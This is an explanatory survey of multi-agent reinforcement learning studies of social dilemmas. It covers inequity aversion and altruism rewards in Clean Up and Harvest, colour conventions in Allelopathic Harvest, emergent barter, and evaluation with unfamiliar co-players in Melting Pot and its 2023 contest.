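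Five agents share a grid that has a river in one part and an apple field in another. Each apple is worth one point, and nothing else earns points. On each step, there is a 50% chance that new waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts with the waste just past that level, so no agent can eat until at least one of them has cleaned the river.

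The paper's appendix gives the chance of a new apple as $0.125x$, where $x$ is the river's saturation with waste. Under this formula, apples would grow fastest when the river is dirtiest. The main text describes the opposite, so the formula is probably a mistake.

Agents clean with a short-range beam. They lose no points for using it, but cleaning takes time, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. Whoever is in the field gets the apples that its work produces. Since new waste appears every two steps on average, the group has to clear about 500 pieces in a 1,000-step episode to keep the river from getting dirtier. Agents can also fine each other with a second beam. When it hits, the shooter loses one point and the target loses 50, but when it misses, neither loses any.

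In Clean Up, agents must work to maintain the shared resource (a provision problem), whereas in Harvest they must limit what they take from it (an appropriation problem). An agent that stood still for a whole episode would cooperate perfectly in Harvest but free-ride in Clean Up. Unlike a stripped patch in Harvest, a neglected river can recover, because agents can clean it at any time and the apples will return.

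All the agents in Harvest can show the same restraint, but a group in Clean Up does well when some agents clean while others pick. The group then has to settle who does the cleaning, which brings no reward to the agent doing it.

### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

Agents that cared only about their own apples failed to cooperate in either game. Hughes and colleagues therefore adapted a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Agent $i$ learns from this reward instead of from its points alone:

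$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t$$

The two gaps are averages over the other $N-1$ agents:

$$\text{behind}_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\, e_j^t - e_i^t)$$

$$\text{ahead}_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(0,\, e_i^t - e_j^t)$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the number of points the agent gets at step $t$, and $e_j^t$ is agent $j$'s running score. The second term of the reward penalizes the agent for having less than others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and the third penalizes it for having more (advantageous inequity aversion). Hughes and colleagues call these penalties crude models of envy and guilt. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their size.

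The penalties compare running scores rather than the points from a single step, because agents rarely eat at the same moment. Each agent's running score fades over time and grows with new points:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ controls how fast old points fade. In a sweep over the two weights, $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ gave the best results.

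Suppose agent A cleans while agent B eats an apple on each of three steps, and $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9 (an invented value). After the third step, B's running score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and A's is 0. If B has only the guilt penalty, its reward for the third apple is 1 − 0.05 × 2.71 ≈ 0.86 instead of 1. If A has only the envy penalty, its reward on that step is −5 × 2.71 = −13.55.

If A keeps cleaning and B eats a fourth apple, A's reward drops to −17.2. If A fines B instead, A loses one point but is no longer behind, so its reward is −1. The envy penalty therefore gives A a strong reason to fine B but no reason to clean, since cleaning only grows more apples for B.

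The guilt penalty is smaller than this on each step, but it accumulates. Each apple stays in B's running score for a while, so it adds to B's penalty on later steps too. As long as B stays ahead, the penalty for one apple totals $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, ignoring the discounting of future rewards. That is half a point if $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9 and a full point if it is 0.95. The total penalty therefore depends on how slowly the running score fades as well as on $\beta$.

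### Which penalty helped in which game

| Penalty | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For being ahead (guilt) | Large gain, but most of the group needs the penalty | Small gain when all five agents have it |
| For being behind (envy) | No gain | Large gain, even if only one agent in five has it |

In Clean Up, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty settled into having two agents do most of the cleaning. Guilt works well here because the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead is to clean, which produces apples for the others. Guilt is a noisier signal in Harvest because who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly.

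Envy worked in Harvest because agents that had fallen behind fined others as they overpicked. Each hit reduced the group's total reward by 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient.

The timing of the penalties also mattered. Delaying the guilt penalty in Clean Up removed its benefit, and the envy penalty in Harvest had to coincide with the overpicking to help. This supports the researchers' explanation that the penalties work as an early warning. An agent loses reward soon after the act, so it doesn't have to connect an empty field with something it did hundreds of steps earlier.

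A simplified model in the paper's appendix helps explain why guilt favours cooperation only when enough others cooperate. In the short run, a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns a smaller amount $c$. If a share $q$ of a large group cooperates, a defector that feels guilt gets $d - \beta(d-c)q$, where $\beta$ now stands for the penalty's whole effect over time. Cooperating is then better only if $\beta q$ is greater than 1. With $\beta = 2$, for example, more than half the group must already be cooperating. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation more easily than it can start it. According to Hughes and colleagues, agents in Clean Up first learn behaviour that produces several cooperators, while agents in Harvest first learn to defect.

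The river, the apples and the fines stay the same, and researchers still measure the group's success in points. Only the reward that each agent learns to maximise changes. It now includes fairness as a second goal, and the weights set how much fairness counts relative to apples. With $\beta = 0.05$, an agent that eats an apple while 20 points ahead of everyone else gets a reward of 0, the same as an agent that eats nothing in a perfectly equal group, so researchers can no longer tell from the reward alone how well either goal was met.

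### Altruism and fairness together

Inequity aversion penalises gaps in reward between agents but doesn't directly reward an agent when others do well. Two papers from 2026 take into account both others' returns and how evenly returns are spread.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent maximise

$$\log V^i + w\sum_{j \neq i}\log V^j$$

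where $V^i$ is agent $i$'s expected long-term payoff and $w$ is its level of altruism, from 0 to 1. Because of the logarithm, doubling a poor agent's payoff counts as much as doubling a rich one's, so an extra apple matters more if it goes to an agent that has few. Economists call this kind of objective proportional fairness.

The researchers tested it in Clean Up with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps. At $w = 1$, when all agents have the same objective, the group ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, split fairly evenly among the agents. Agents trained to maximise the plain sum of everyone's payoffs ate only about 40. Two of them learned to pick apples while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8.

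With the better of the two learning algorithms, groups did best at an altruism level of $w = 0.7$ and worst at $w = 1$. They also ate fewer apples at $w = 0.2$, probably because the agents had too little incentive to clean.

These gains need testing under harder conditions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that seven agents put too little pressure on the apple supply and that their algorithms are not proven to converge. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 40 million in the Gathering experiments, so the plain-sum agents may simply have learned more slowly.

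*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* appeared online in 2026 but carries the reference line of a 2022 conference. For two agents, its method turns their future returns into one utility:

$$u = \left(s\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The coefficient $s$ sets how selfish the agent is, and a lower $\rho$ gives more weight to equality. With $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5, the same as returns of 5 and 5. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.5 reduces the value of the unequal pair to 4 but doesn't change the value of the equal pair.

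The researchers tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Efficiency is the group's points per step.

| Training reward | Clean Up efficiency | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |
| Average of both agents' points | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
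| Own points only | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |

In Clean Up, raising the altruism coefficient increased cleaning, up to a point. Raising the fairness coefficient barely changed the total amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, altruism accounted for most of the effect, since returns were already nearly equal without any concern for fairness.

The Harvest figures come from a single random seed, so they are weaker evidence than the ten runs of Clean Up. In Harvest, inequity aversion did worse than selfishness for pairs, although it had helped groups of five in the 2018 experiments. This gives some support to a reviewer of the original paper who doubted that the benefit would extend beyond selected games and settings (NeurIPS, 2018).

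### What a fairness term has to know

Inequity aversion also assumes that agents can see each other's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) drops this assumption. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses that predictor on what it sees others do to estimate what it would have earned in their place. During training, each agent still receives the other agents' observations and actions.

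They also add an estimate of future earnings to the running score. Without this estimate, an agent that has just cleaned the river has a low score, even though apples will soon grow for it. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, agents with access to the true rewards produced more, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

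A harder problem arises when agents start out unequal. *Fairness over Equality* gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom always gets five extra years because of a prior conviction. If the first prisoner cooperates and the one with the conviction defects, the cooperator gets three years and the defector gets five. A guilt penalty would then fall on the cooperator, who has the shorter sentence but is being exploited. The paper proposes rescaling each agent's running score between its own lowest and highest values so far before comparing it with other agents' scores. After rescaling, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1.

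### Solving the dilemma or removing it

A sceptic could say that these methods remove the dilemma instead of solving it. The dilemma exists because agents earn more reward by free-riding, and the programmer has changed the rewards so that they no longer do.

The two-player analysis by Xu and colleagues shows how far this is true. With their objective, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once

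$$w \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

For a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 4, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, the threshold is about 0.16. Above it, greed is gone, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until $w$ reaches about 0.76. Between these values the players face a Stag Hunt, in which each still has reason to fear cooperating alone. Above 0.76, the rewards they learn from no longer form a dilemma.

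Removing the dilemma doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to play well. In Clean Up, the agents that maximised the plain sum of payoffs had no conflict of interest, yet they ate only 40 apples. An agent that gets credit for everyone's apples has trouble telling which of its own actions helped, and may learn to do nothing. Hughes and colleagues give this as one reason not to train agents on the group's total payoff, even when designers control every agent. They add that the total may be unavailable in practice, and that agents trained on it may adapt too closely to particular partners.

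The Harvest group with one envious agent is the paper's best evidence against the objection that the programmer removed the dilemma. The other four agents learned only from their own points, and they stopped overpicking because the envious agent fined them with a beam that was already in the rules. The programmer had not removed the dilemma for those four, but still had to give the envious agent a reason to spend points on fining them.

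Guilt in Clean Up is easier to exploit. A selfish newcomer could stay in the field and eat the apples that the others' cleaning produced, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents need the rest of the group to be guilty too. They also present inequity aversion as a model of how people cooperate. In laboratory games where one person divides a sum of money with a stranger, most people give away between 10% and 50%, and agents with the guilt penalty likewise gave up apples in a small two-player version. This makes the preference plausible, but the researchers chose the weights that worked well in the games and did not fit them to measurements of people.

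One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested that a study of how such preferences could evolve should report how many apples each type of agent collects in mixed groups. If guilty agents consistently collect fewer apples than selfish ones in the same group, selection would tend to eliminate them, even if groups made up entirely of guilty agents do best.

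## Allelopathic Harvest and other games with several kinds of resource

A game can have many kinds of resource and still only one objective. Suppose a red berry is worth two points and a blue berry one. An agent gets a reward of 10 for eating three red and four blue berries, and the same reward for eating five red ones. It learns only from the total, so the game has one objective. The game would have two objectives if the agent instead received a separate score for each color, (6, 4), as with the vector rewards in the MOMAland library.

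Several benchmarks have more than one resource type, including Mushrooms and Coop Mining in the Melting Pot and SocialJax test suites, and OpenSocialJax, which has coloured apples. A second type can change a social dilemma considerably even if every item adds to the same reward. Agents may specialise and trade, disagree about which resource to grow, or switch to one resource when the other runs out.

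### A field that grows best in one colour

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, built Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents disagree over which colour of berry to grow. The 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants, which starts with 137 plants in each of five colours. Each agent gets two points for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and one point for any other ripe berry. After its berry is eaten, a plant becomes unripe and can ripen again.

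The more plants of one colour there are in the whole field, the faster each of them ripens. Agents can use this by recolouring unripe plants with planting beams, one for each colour. They also have a beam that removes another agent for 200 steps. An episode lasts 8,000 steps, so agents that recolour the field early benefit for a long time.

A plant's chance of ripening rises more and more steeply as its colour spreads. The formula in the paper's appendix gives probabilities far above 1, so it must contain a mistake. This example instead uses an invented rule with a similar shape. In a field of ten unripe plants, each plant's chance of ripening on the next step is 10% times the square of its colour's share of the field. The last two columns show how many points the new berries would be worth to an agent that ate them all.

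| Field | New ripe berries per step | Points if the agent prefers red | Points if it prefers blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 blue | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 8 red, 2 blue | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| 10 red | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that prefers blue gets the most from an all-blue field, but it still gets more from an all-red field than from a mixed one. Game theorists call this kind of conflict Bach or Stravinsky, after two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. It is a coordination problem but not necessarily a social dilemma, because neither person gains by going to a concert alone.

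The dilemma in Allelopathic Harvest comes from replanting. An agent can't eat while it is planting, and the extra berries go to whoever reaches them first, so each agent does better if others do the planting. The game resembles Clean Up in this respect, but a field of one colour needs no upkeep, unlike the river in Clean Up, which needs constant cleaning. Agents also cannot exhaust the plants by eating too much.

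### Why the agents stopped planting

Köster and colleagues separated the disagreement over colours from the temptation to free-ride by changing the agents' tastes and the starting field.

| Starting field | Tastes | Remaining problem | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | Everyone prefers yellow | None | Most |
| All yellow | Four equal groups, each preferring a different colour | Unequal rewards | Most |
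| Five colours equally | Everyone prefers the same colour | Free-riding | Fewer |
| Five colours equally | Four equal groups, each preferring a different colour | Free-riding and disagreement | Fewest |

In the yellow field with four groups, at least 18 of the 24 agents preferred another colour, yet they learned to leave it yellow. Köster and colleagues report that a yellow field also stayed yellow when every agent preferred red, although an all-red field would have doubled the value of every berry.

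Their proof that a single-colour field is a Nash equilibrium helps explain this. Let $F(x)$ be the ripening chance for a colour that covers a share $x$ of the field. Suppose one agent can recolour a small share $\delta$, and its favourite berry is worth $t$ times as much to it as one of the dominant colour. Recolouring does not pay as long as

$$t < \frac{F(1) - F(1-\delta)}{F(\delta)}$$

With the invented squared rule and one plant in ten, the right-hand side is (1 − 0.81)/0.01 = 19. An agent would have to value its favourite colour 19 times as highly as the others before it gained by planting it alone. In most of the experiments, $t$ was only 2.

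When all agents preferred the same colour but started with five colours, the leading colour still covered only 58% of the field on average, or about 400 plants. Köster and colleagues attribute this to free-riding, because beyond that level an agent gains more by eating than by planting. A planter probably also passes up more ripe berries as the field improves. All 24 agents share the benefit of each new plant.

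Free-riding may explain this result, but the agents may also have had trouble learning how to finish the job. Rewarding every agent for the whole group's harvest would help distinguish these explanations. If the agents still stopped near 58%, the temptation to free-ride could not be the main reason.

With four equal groups and five starting colours, agents planted over each other's work, removed each other more often and ate the fewest berries. Agents could get past this stage when one group was larger. In a longer experiment, 11 agents preferred red and the other three groups had 5, 4 and 4 members. If each agent had planted only its favourite colour, red would have covered about 46% of the field. Each group planted its own colour at first, but then the blue group and later the yellow group began planting red, and total planting fell. Köster and colleagues call this a convention because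 agents worked towards a colour they would not have chosen based on their own tastes.

The convention formed slowly over training, not by negotiation within an episode. To test this, the researchers trained 12 neural networks and drew from them at random to control the 24 players, so the most popular colour could vary between episodes. The agents did not learn to switch to whichever colour had the most supporters in a given episode.

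Tastes and numbers can decide the winner, and so can a colour's brightness. When the four groups were equal in size, making one colour brighter on the screen made it dominate. Köster and colleagues compare this to people settling on a prominent meeting place, but the cause here is how the networks process images. The researchers balanced the colours in their main experiments, and other games with added resource types need the same balancing.

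In the Commons Game, the beam that agents use to remove each other made the apples last longer. In Allelopathic Harvest, disabling the beam helped one colour spread further, probably because the plants can't run out, so removing some agents does nothing to preserve them.

### Trading apples for bananas

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) studies Fruit Market, a world in which agents can carry and trade fruit. Agents in Allelopathic Harvest can't exchange red berries for blue ones. Fruit Market has five apple farmers and five banana farmers. An apple farmer at a ripe apple tree always picks two apples on the next step. At a banana tree, it has a 5% chance per step of picking two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average. It gets one point for eating an apple and eight for eating a banana. For banana farmers, the harvesting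 odds and rewards are reversed.

In Fruit Market, an apple farmer that picks two apples can eat them for 2 points or, if the exchange rate is one for one, trade them for two bananas worth 16. Players choose from 18 offers, such as giving three apples for two bananas. If two players within four squares of each other make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit automatically, so neither can take the other's fruit without handing over its own. Players therefore gain from cooperating but have little of the temptation to cheat that would make trading a social dilemma. They also can't deplete the trees, which bear fruit again 50 steps after each harvest.

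The agents learned to specialise in the fruit they were good at picking and trade it for the one they preferred. When both kinds of tree were equally common, they settled on trading three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas. The rules did not require either exchange rate. Both sides do better by trading at any available rate, from one apple for three bananas to three apples for one banana, than by eating the fruit they pick most easily.

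Demand had less effect than supply. Making apples five times as valuable to banana farmers changed neither the price of apples nor the number produced. Johanson and colleagues describe these experiments as a partial success.

Prices also came to vary by location. One map had many apple trees on the left, many banana trees on the right and an even mixture in the middle. When agents could walk everywhere, the price of apples was the same across the map. With thin walls that agents could trade across but not walk through, an apple sold for about two-thirds of a banana at the left border and one and a half bananas at the right. Thick walls stopped trade between regions, and prices went to the limits the game allowed, a third of a banana on the left and three bananas on the right.

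The thin walls allowed some agents to become merchants. When the researchers cut the number of trees in the middle region by three quarters, about half the agents there began to buy fruit on one side and sell it on the other. The apple farmers that did this earned 22% more than those that did not, and the banana farmers 32% more. These figures compare only a handful of agents in one trained population, so the exact percentages mean little. But the agents learned to give up fruit they could have eaten at once in return for more later.

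Trade depended on seemingly minor details. Agents lose one point per step if they go more than 30 steps without eating. They soon learned to almost always avoid this, yet when Johanson and colleagues removed the hunger penalty, trade did not develop. Without the penalty, agents ate their fruit immediately and had nothing to offer. They also spent more time picking the fruit they preferred, even though they picked it slowly. Trade returned, still without the penalty, when each farmer could pick only its own kind of fruit.

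### Exchange without a trading rule

Johanson and colleagues also tried letting agents drop fruit and pick it up instead of making offers, but the agents learned not to give anything away. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got agents to learn exchange with these simple actions by giving them a reason to spend time together.

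Four equally skilled agents gather fruits on the left of the map and greens on the right. An agent gets 1 point for eating both foods in the same step but only 0.1 for eating one, so the foods are complements: each is worth more with the other. Agents also get points for gathering newly grown food. Each agent's reward is a single number, so it has one objective despite the two kinds of food.

At night, agents lose up to ten points per step unless they stand near a campfire in the middle of the map. The day is too short to visit both sides of the map, so they usually arrive at the fire with one kind of food and have nothing to do until morning. For about the first 55,000 rounds of training they just waited, and then they began to trade. Two agents stood a square apart, each put down half a unit of food, and they swapped places to pick up what the other had left. In four of five runs, the agents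 formed two pairs that traded this way, and the group exchanged about nine units of each food over three nights.

Unlike the automatic swaps in Fruit Market, this is a social dilemma, though a mild one. Garbus and Pollack roughly estimate that an agent gains 4.5 points from a successful swap, loses 0.5 by giving without receiving, and would gain about 5 by taking without giving. If neither agent offers anything, both stay at 0. These are the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed and fear both at 0.5, but the pair gains far more by trading than either agent could gain by cheating.

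The researchers took control of agents and tried to cheat their partners, either by taking back an offer after the partner had made its own, or by grabbing the partner's food without leaving any. Every partner protected its food. Changing places helps with this, because an agent has time to retrieve its offer if the other does not make one. But a third agent controlled by the researchers stole food from seven of the eight pairs.

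In the fifth run, one agent had greens that two others needed. It dropped some for one of them, then traded with the other while the first went to collect the food. When the researchers prevented this gift, the agent that usually received it stood in the way and disrupted the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, a hypothesis from anthropology that owners let others take food when it isn't worth defending. The gift looks more like an exchange of food for staying out of the way, since the owner gives up the food before anyone tries to take it. The behaviour also appeared in three of ten further runs, in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

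In the remaining runs with unequal supplies, agents swapped nearly one for one, even though there were three units of one food for every two of the other. Scarcity did affect the price in Fruit Market, where agents had a full range of offers to choose from.

The campfire mattered because agents spent time together beside it. When the penalty for darkness was at most three points per step, agents stayed out late to gather both foods themselves, and they traded less and earned less in total than under the harsher penalty. Without any penalty, some agents dropped food they did not need, but hardly any gave food in return. Agents could have gained by trading in all these worlds, but whether they learned to do so depended on how heavily the designers penalized darkness.

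### When another resource can take the place of the first

Fruits and greens are worth more together, but other resources can replace one another. Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, provide a model in which this could matter. Their fishery has several resources, each with its own stock, growth rate and price, and harvesters may be better at catching some than others. If $x$ is what remains of a stock after a harvest, the next stock is

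$$x\,e^{g(1 - x/S)}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $S$ is the level at which an unharvested stock settles. With $g = 1$, a stock at a quarter of that level roughly doubles in one step if everyone leaves it alone. The catch per unit of effort is proportional to the stock, so at a quarter of $S$ it is also only a quarter of what it would be at $S$. A harvester therefore has some reason to move to another stock before the first is gone.

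But the model limits effort on each resource separately. Apart from costs, nothing stops a harvester from working every stock as hard as it can, so adding a second stock doesn't necessarily reduce harvesting of the first. In a grid world, an agent can be in only one place at a time.

The fishery also shows the difference between resource types and objectives. Each harvester earns a single profit from everything it catches. A separate learning program sets the prices, and its designers can give weight to several goals, including sustainability, fairness, and the welfare of buyers and sellers. Danassis and colleagues found that where resources were scarce, this program preserved them better than ordinary market prices did.

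A second resource can weaken a commons dilemma, as an invented example shows. Two boats share a lake for a season. A boat cooperates by staying in port for the first half, while the fish spawn, and defects by fishing from the start. If both defect, no fish are left for the second half. If the lake also has crabs, which never run out, a boat with nothing else to do can earn two points by catching them for half a season.

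| | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Crabs available all season | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Crabs available only in the second half | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

When the boats can catch only fish, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If crabs are also available all season, a boat can earn two points from them while it waits for the fish to spawn. This removes greed and makes the game a Stag Hunt.

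Crabs that arrive only in the second half help just the boats that have already emptied the lake. Mutual defection now leaves each boat two points worse off than mutual cooperation, instead of four. But fear rises from one to three, and the fish are in more danger. If the late crabs were worth more than four points, two boats that emptied the lake would earn more than two that spared it. The rewards would no longer pose a dilemma, and the group's return would rise as the fish disappeared. A researcher would notice the loss of fish only by recording each stock separately.

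## Melting Pot and SocialJax: standard test suites

The results described so far are hard to compare because most researchers changed the game as well as the agents. Twelve agents played the original Commons Game, groups of five played Harvest in the inequity-aversion experiments, and other researchers tested pairs. If agents trained with one method collect 400 apples and agents trained with another collect 300 in a different version of the game, the gap may come from the map or the number of players. Melting Pot, a collection of games and test procedures from DeepMind and Google, lets researchers test their agents on the same versions. SocialJax is a faster suite based on it.

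### Why sharing the rules is not enough

Agents that train together for millions of steps also adapt to each other's habits. Suppose agents in one group always pass each other on the left, while those in another always pass on the right. Both groups move smoothly and get high scores, but an agent that switches groups keeps bumping into the others. Researchers who test agents only with their training partners can't tell whether the agents have learned to cooperate or merely got used to each other.

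In image recognition, researchers avoid a similar problem by testing programs on pictures that were not in the training data. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, point out that creating a new test game takes much more work than adding a new picture, about as much as making a small computer game. But in a game with several players, each agent is part of the others' environment, so new co-players create a new task on the same map. Researchers can train these co-players in advance and keep them for testing.

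### Substrates, scenarios and strangers

In Melting Pot, a *substrate* is a game's map, objects and rules. The agents under test are the *focal* players. A *background population* is a set of pre-trained players, called bots, that the focal players never meet in training. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population and specifies how many players are focal and how many are bots.

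Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, by any method, and may let agents see each other's rewards. In the scenarios, agents can't see those rewards or learn any further. Focal players outnumber bots in resident mode, which mostly tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, where bots are the majority, the test is mostly whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's customs.

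The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the $m$ focal players:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R^i]$$

The bots' returns do not count. Since a good return in one game may be a poor one in another, the researchers then rescale it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R} - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{best}} - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}$$

The worst agent tested on a scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. To make these limits meaningful, the researchers include an agent that moves at random and an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return.

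A program fills each focal seat by drawing at random from the trained population, so a group can't rely on a fixed division of labour. In the guilt-averse groups in Clean Up, for example, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. If the program draws five players from such a group with replacement, about 8% of games include neither of them. Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise this kind of specialisation. They also include tests in which copies of one agent fill every seat, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

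### A test in Commons Harvest

Melting Pot has three versions of the Commons Game. In *Commons Harvest: Open*, every player can reach every patch of apples. In *Closed*, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend. In *Partnership*, defending a room takes two players, so they must trust each other to guard it and not to overpick its apples.

The following scenario for the Open version uses invented numbers. Seven agents have trained together, learned to leave the last apple in each patch, and collect 60 apples each. In the test, five of them play with two bots that eat every apple they can reach. The bots strip several patches and get 45 apples each, while the focal players get 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The focal per-capita return is 20. If random agents get 5 and the exploiter gets 45, the score is (20 − 5)/(45 − 5), or about 0.38. The training return of 60 did not indicate how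 much two greedy bots could lower the focal players' returns.

In visitor mode, two focal players might instead join five bots that spare the last apples. Two greedy visitors could score very well without cooperating, by eating what the bots leave. The same greedy agents would do badly as residents, because five of them would empty the map. A population therefore has to do well in both modes.

The bots' average return would also show which visitors are greedy. Leibo and colleagues propose this average as a secondary measure, along with how equally returns are distributed among the bots. In their tests, bots usually earned more when they played with agents trained to maximise the group's reward.

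### Who writes the strangers?

A designer first decides how a bot should behave and chooses a reward to produce this behaviour. A short program can then combine several simple behaviours. One bot in Clean Up, for instance, cleans only when other players are cleaning. Finally, the designer runs 10 to 30 episodes to check that the bot behaves as intended, and rejects it if not.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor scenario for Allelopathic Harvest, the game in which agents disagree over which colour of berry to grow. Four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. Melting Pot's version has three colours, and a plant's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of its colour. A field of one colour therefore produces three times as many berries as an even mixture, so the four visitors do best to accept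 green.

This design makes the score depend on who wrote the bots. If the designer expects players to solve Clean Up by reciprocating, agents that have found another good arrangement may get a low score because the bots aren't built to follow it. No one knows how closely the bots resemble the people or programs an agent would meet elsewhere.

All agents face the same bots, so their scores can at least be compared with each other, which partly answers this objection. Melting Pot is also open source, so other researchers can add scenarios, and better agents can serve as new bots. These are reasons to use the scores to compare algorithms, but a score of 0.8 still does not measure how cooperative an agent is in general.

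### What the first agents did with strangers

The 2021 Melting Pot suite had about 85 scenarios, and its games were for two to sixteen players. Agapiou and colleagues expanded it to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Some are purely competitive and others purely cooperative, but most have mixed incentives.

In both releases, the researchers tested three learning algorithms, training each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" variants, in which each agent received the group's average reward. Overall, these variants did worse with unfamiliar agents than selfish agents. In Melting Pot's version of the Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial variants did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but scored closer to random agents in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

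Prosocial training helped in harsher dilemmas. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random ones. In the 2022 tests, prosocial agents also did best in the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest. Doing well across the suite would therefore require agents that can adjust how they balance their own interest against the group's.

The ranking of the algorithms was less stable. In 2021, V-MPO came first and A3C, a simpler algorithm, came last, but a year later an updated A3C came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component that adjusts for the size of rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021 and A3C did not. They tuned the algorithms only lightly and ran each three times per game, and they warn against treating the results as definitive. A standard test can show which algorithm did better, but not whether its central idea or some smaller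 component was responsible.

Rescaling the returns can also mislead. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins costs that player points, no algorithm learned to cooperate, but the rescaled scores were high because the random agent had a large negative return. Suppose the random agent gets −200, a selfish agent gets 0, and the best agent tested gets 10. The selfish agent's score is then 200/210, or 0.95, even if two cooperators could have earned 160.

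The exploiter isn't a reliable upper limit either. It did no better than the random agent in one Clean Up scenario and one *Commons Harvest: Closed* scenario. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might set a better limit in games that require cooperation.

Some later work uses Melting Pot's games without its test scenarios, in which agents play with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate, trains and tests them on four of the games in this way. All agents receive the sum of everyone's rewards, so there is no social dilemma. This setup suits a study of communication, but the results are not comparable with Melting Pot scores.

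### The 2023 contest

A contest at the NeurIPS 2023 conference tested the protocol on a larger scale, with more than 600 participants in over 100 teams (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The teams entered agents for four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Territory: Rooms*, in which players claim parts of the map and can attack each other.

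Teams could inspect the bots in 22 practice scenarios, but not those in the 51 scenarios used for the final ranking. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Teams had already received some feedback on the final scenarios, because the organisers scored entries on 12 of the 51 during a ten-day practice phase and let teams adjust their agents in response.

The winner's makers wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of having it learn its behaviour. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a hard-coded entry of this kind by the team Marlshmallows. In Clean Up, its agents first line up at the western wall. At step 35, the two nearest the river become cleaners and the others at the wall pick apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner switches to picking apples if it has seen enough other players in the water during the last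 20 steps.

In Territory, the agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They take any neighbour that does not perform the same sequence to be a bot and treat it as an opponent. The contest allowed no direct communication between agents, but it could not prevent them from identifying each other through their actions. Another team, called rookie, planned for its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to identify each other by turning blue, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, found out on the last day, and did poorly in that game.

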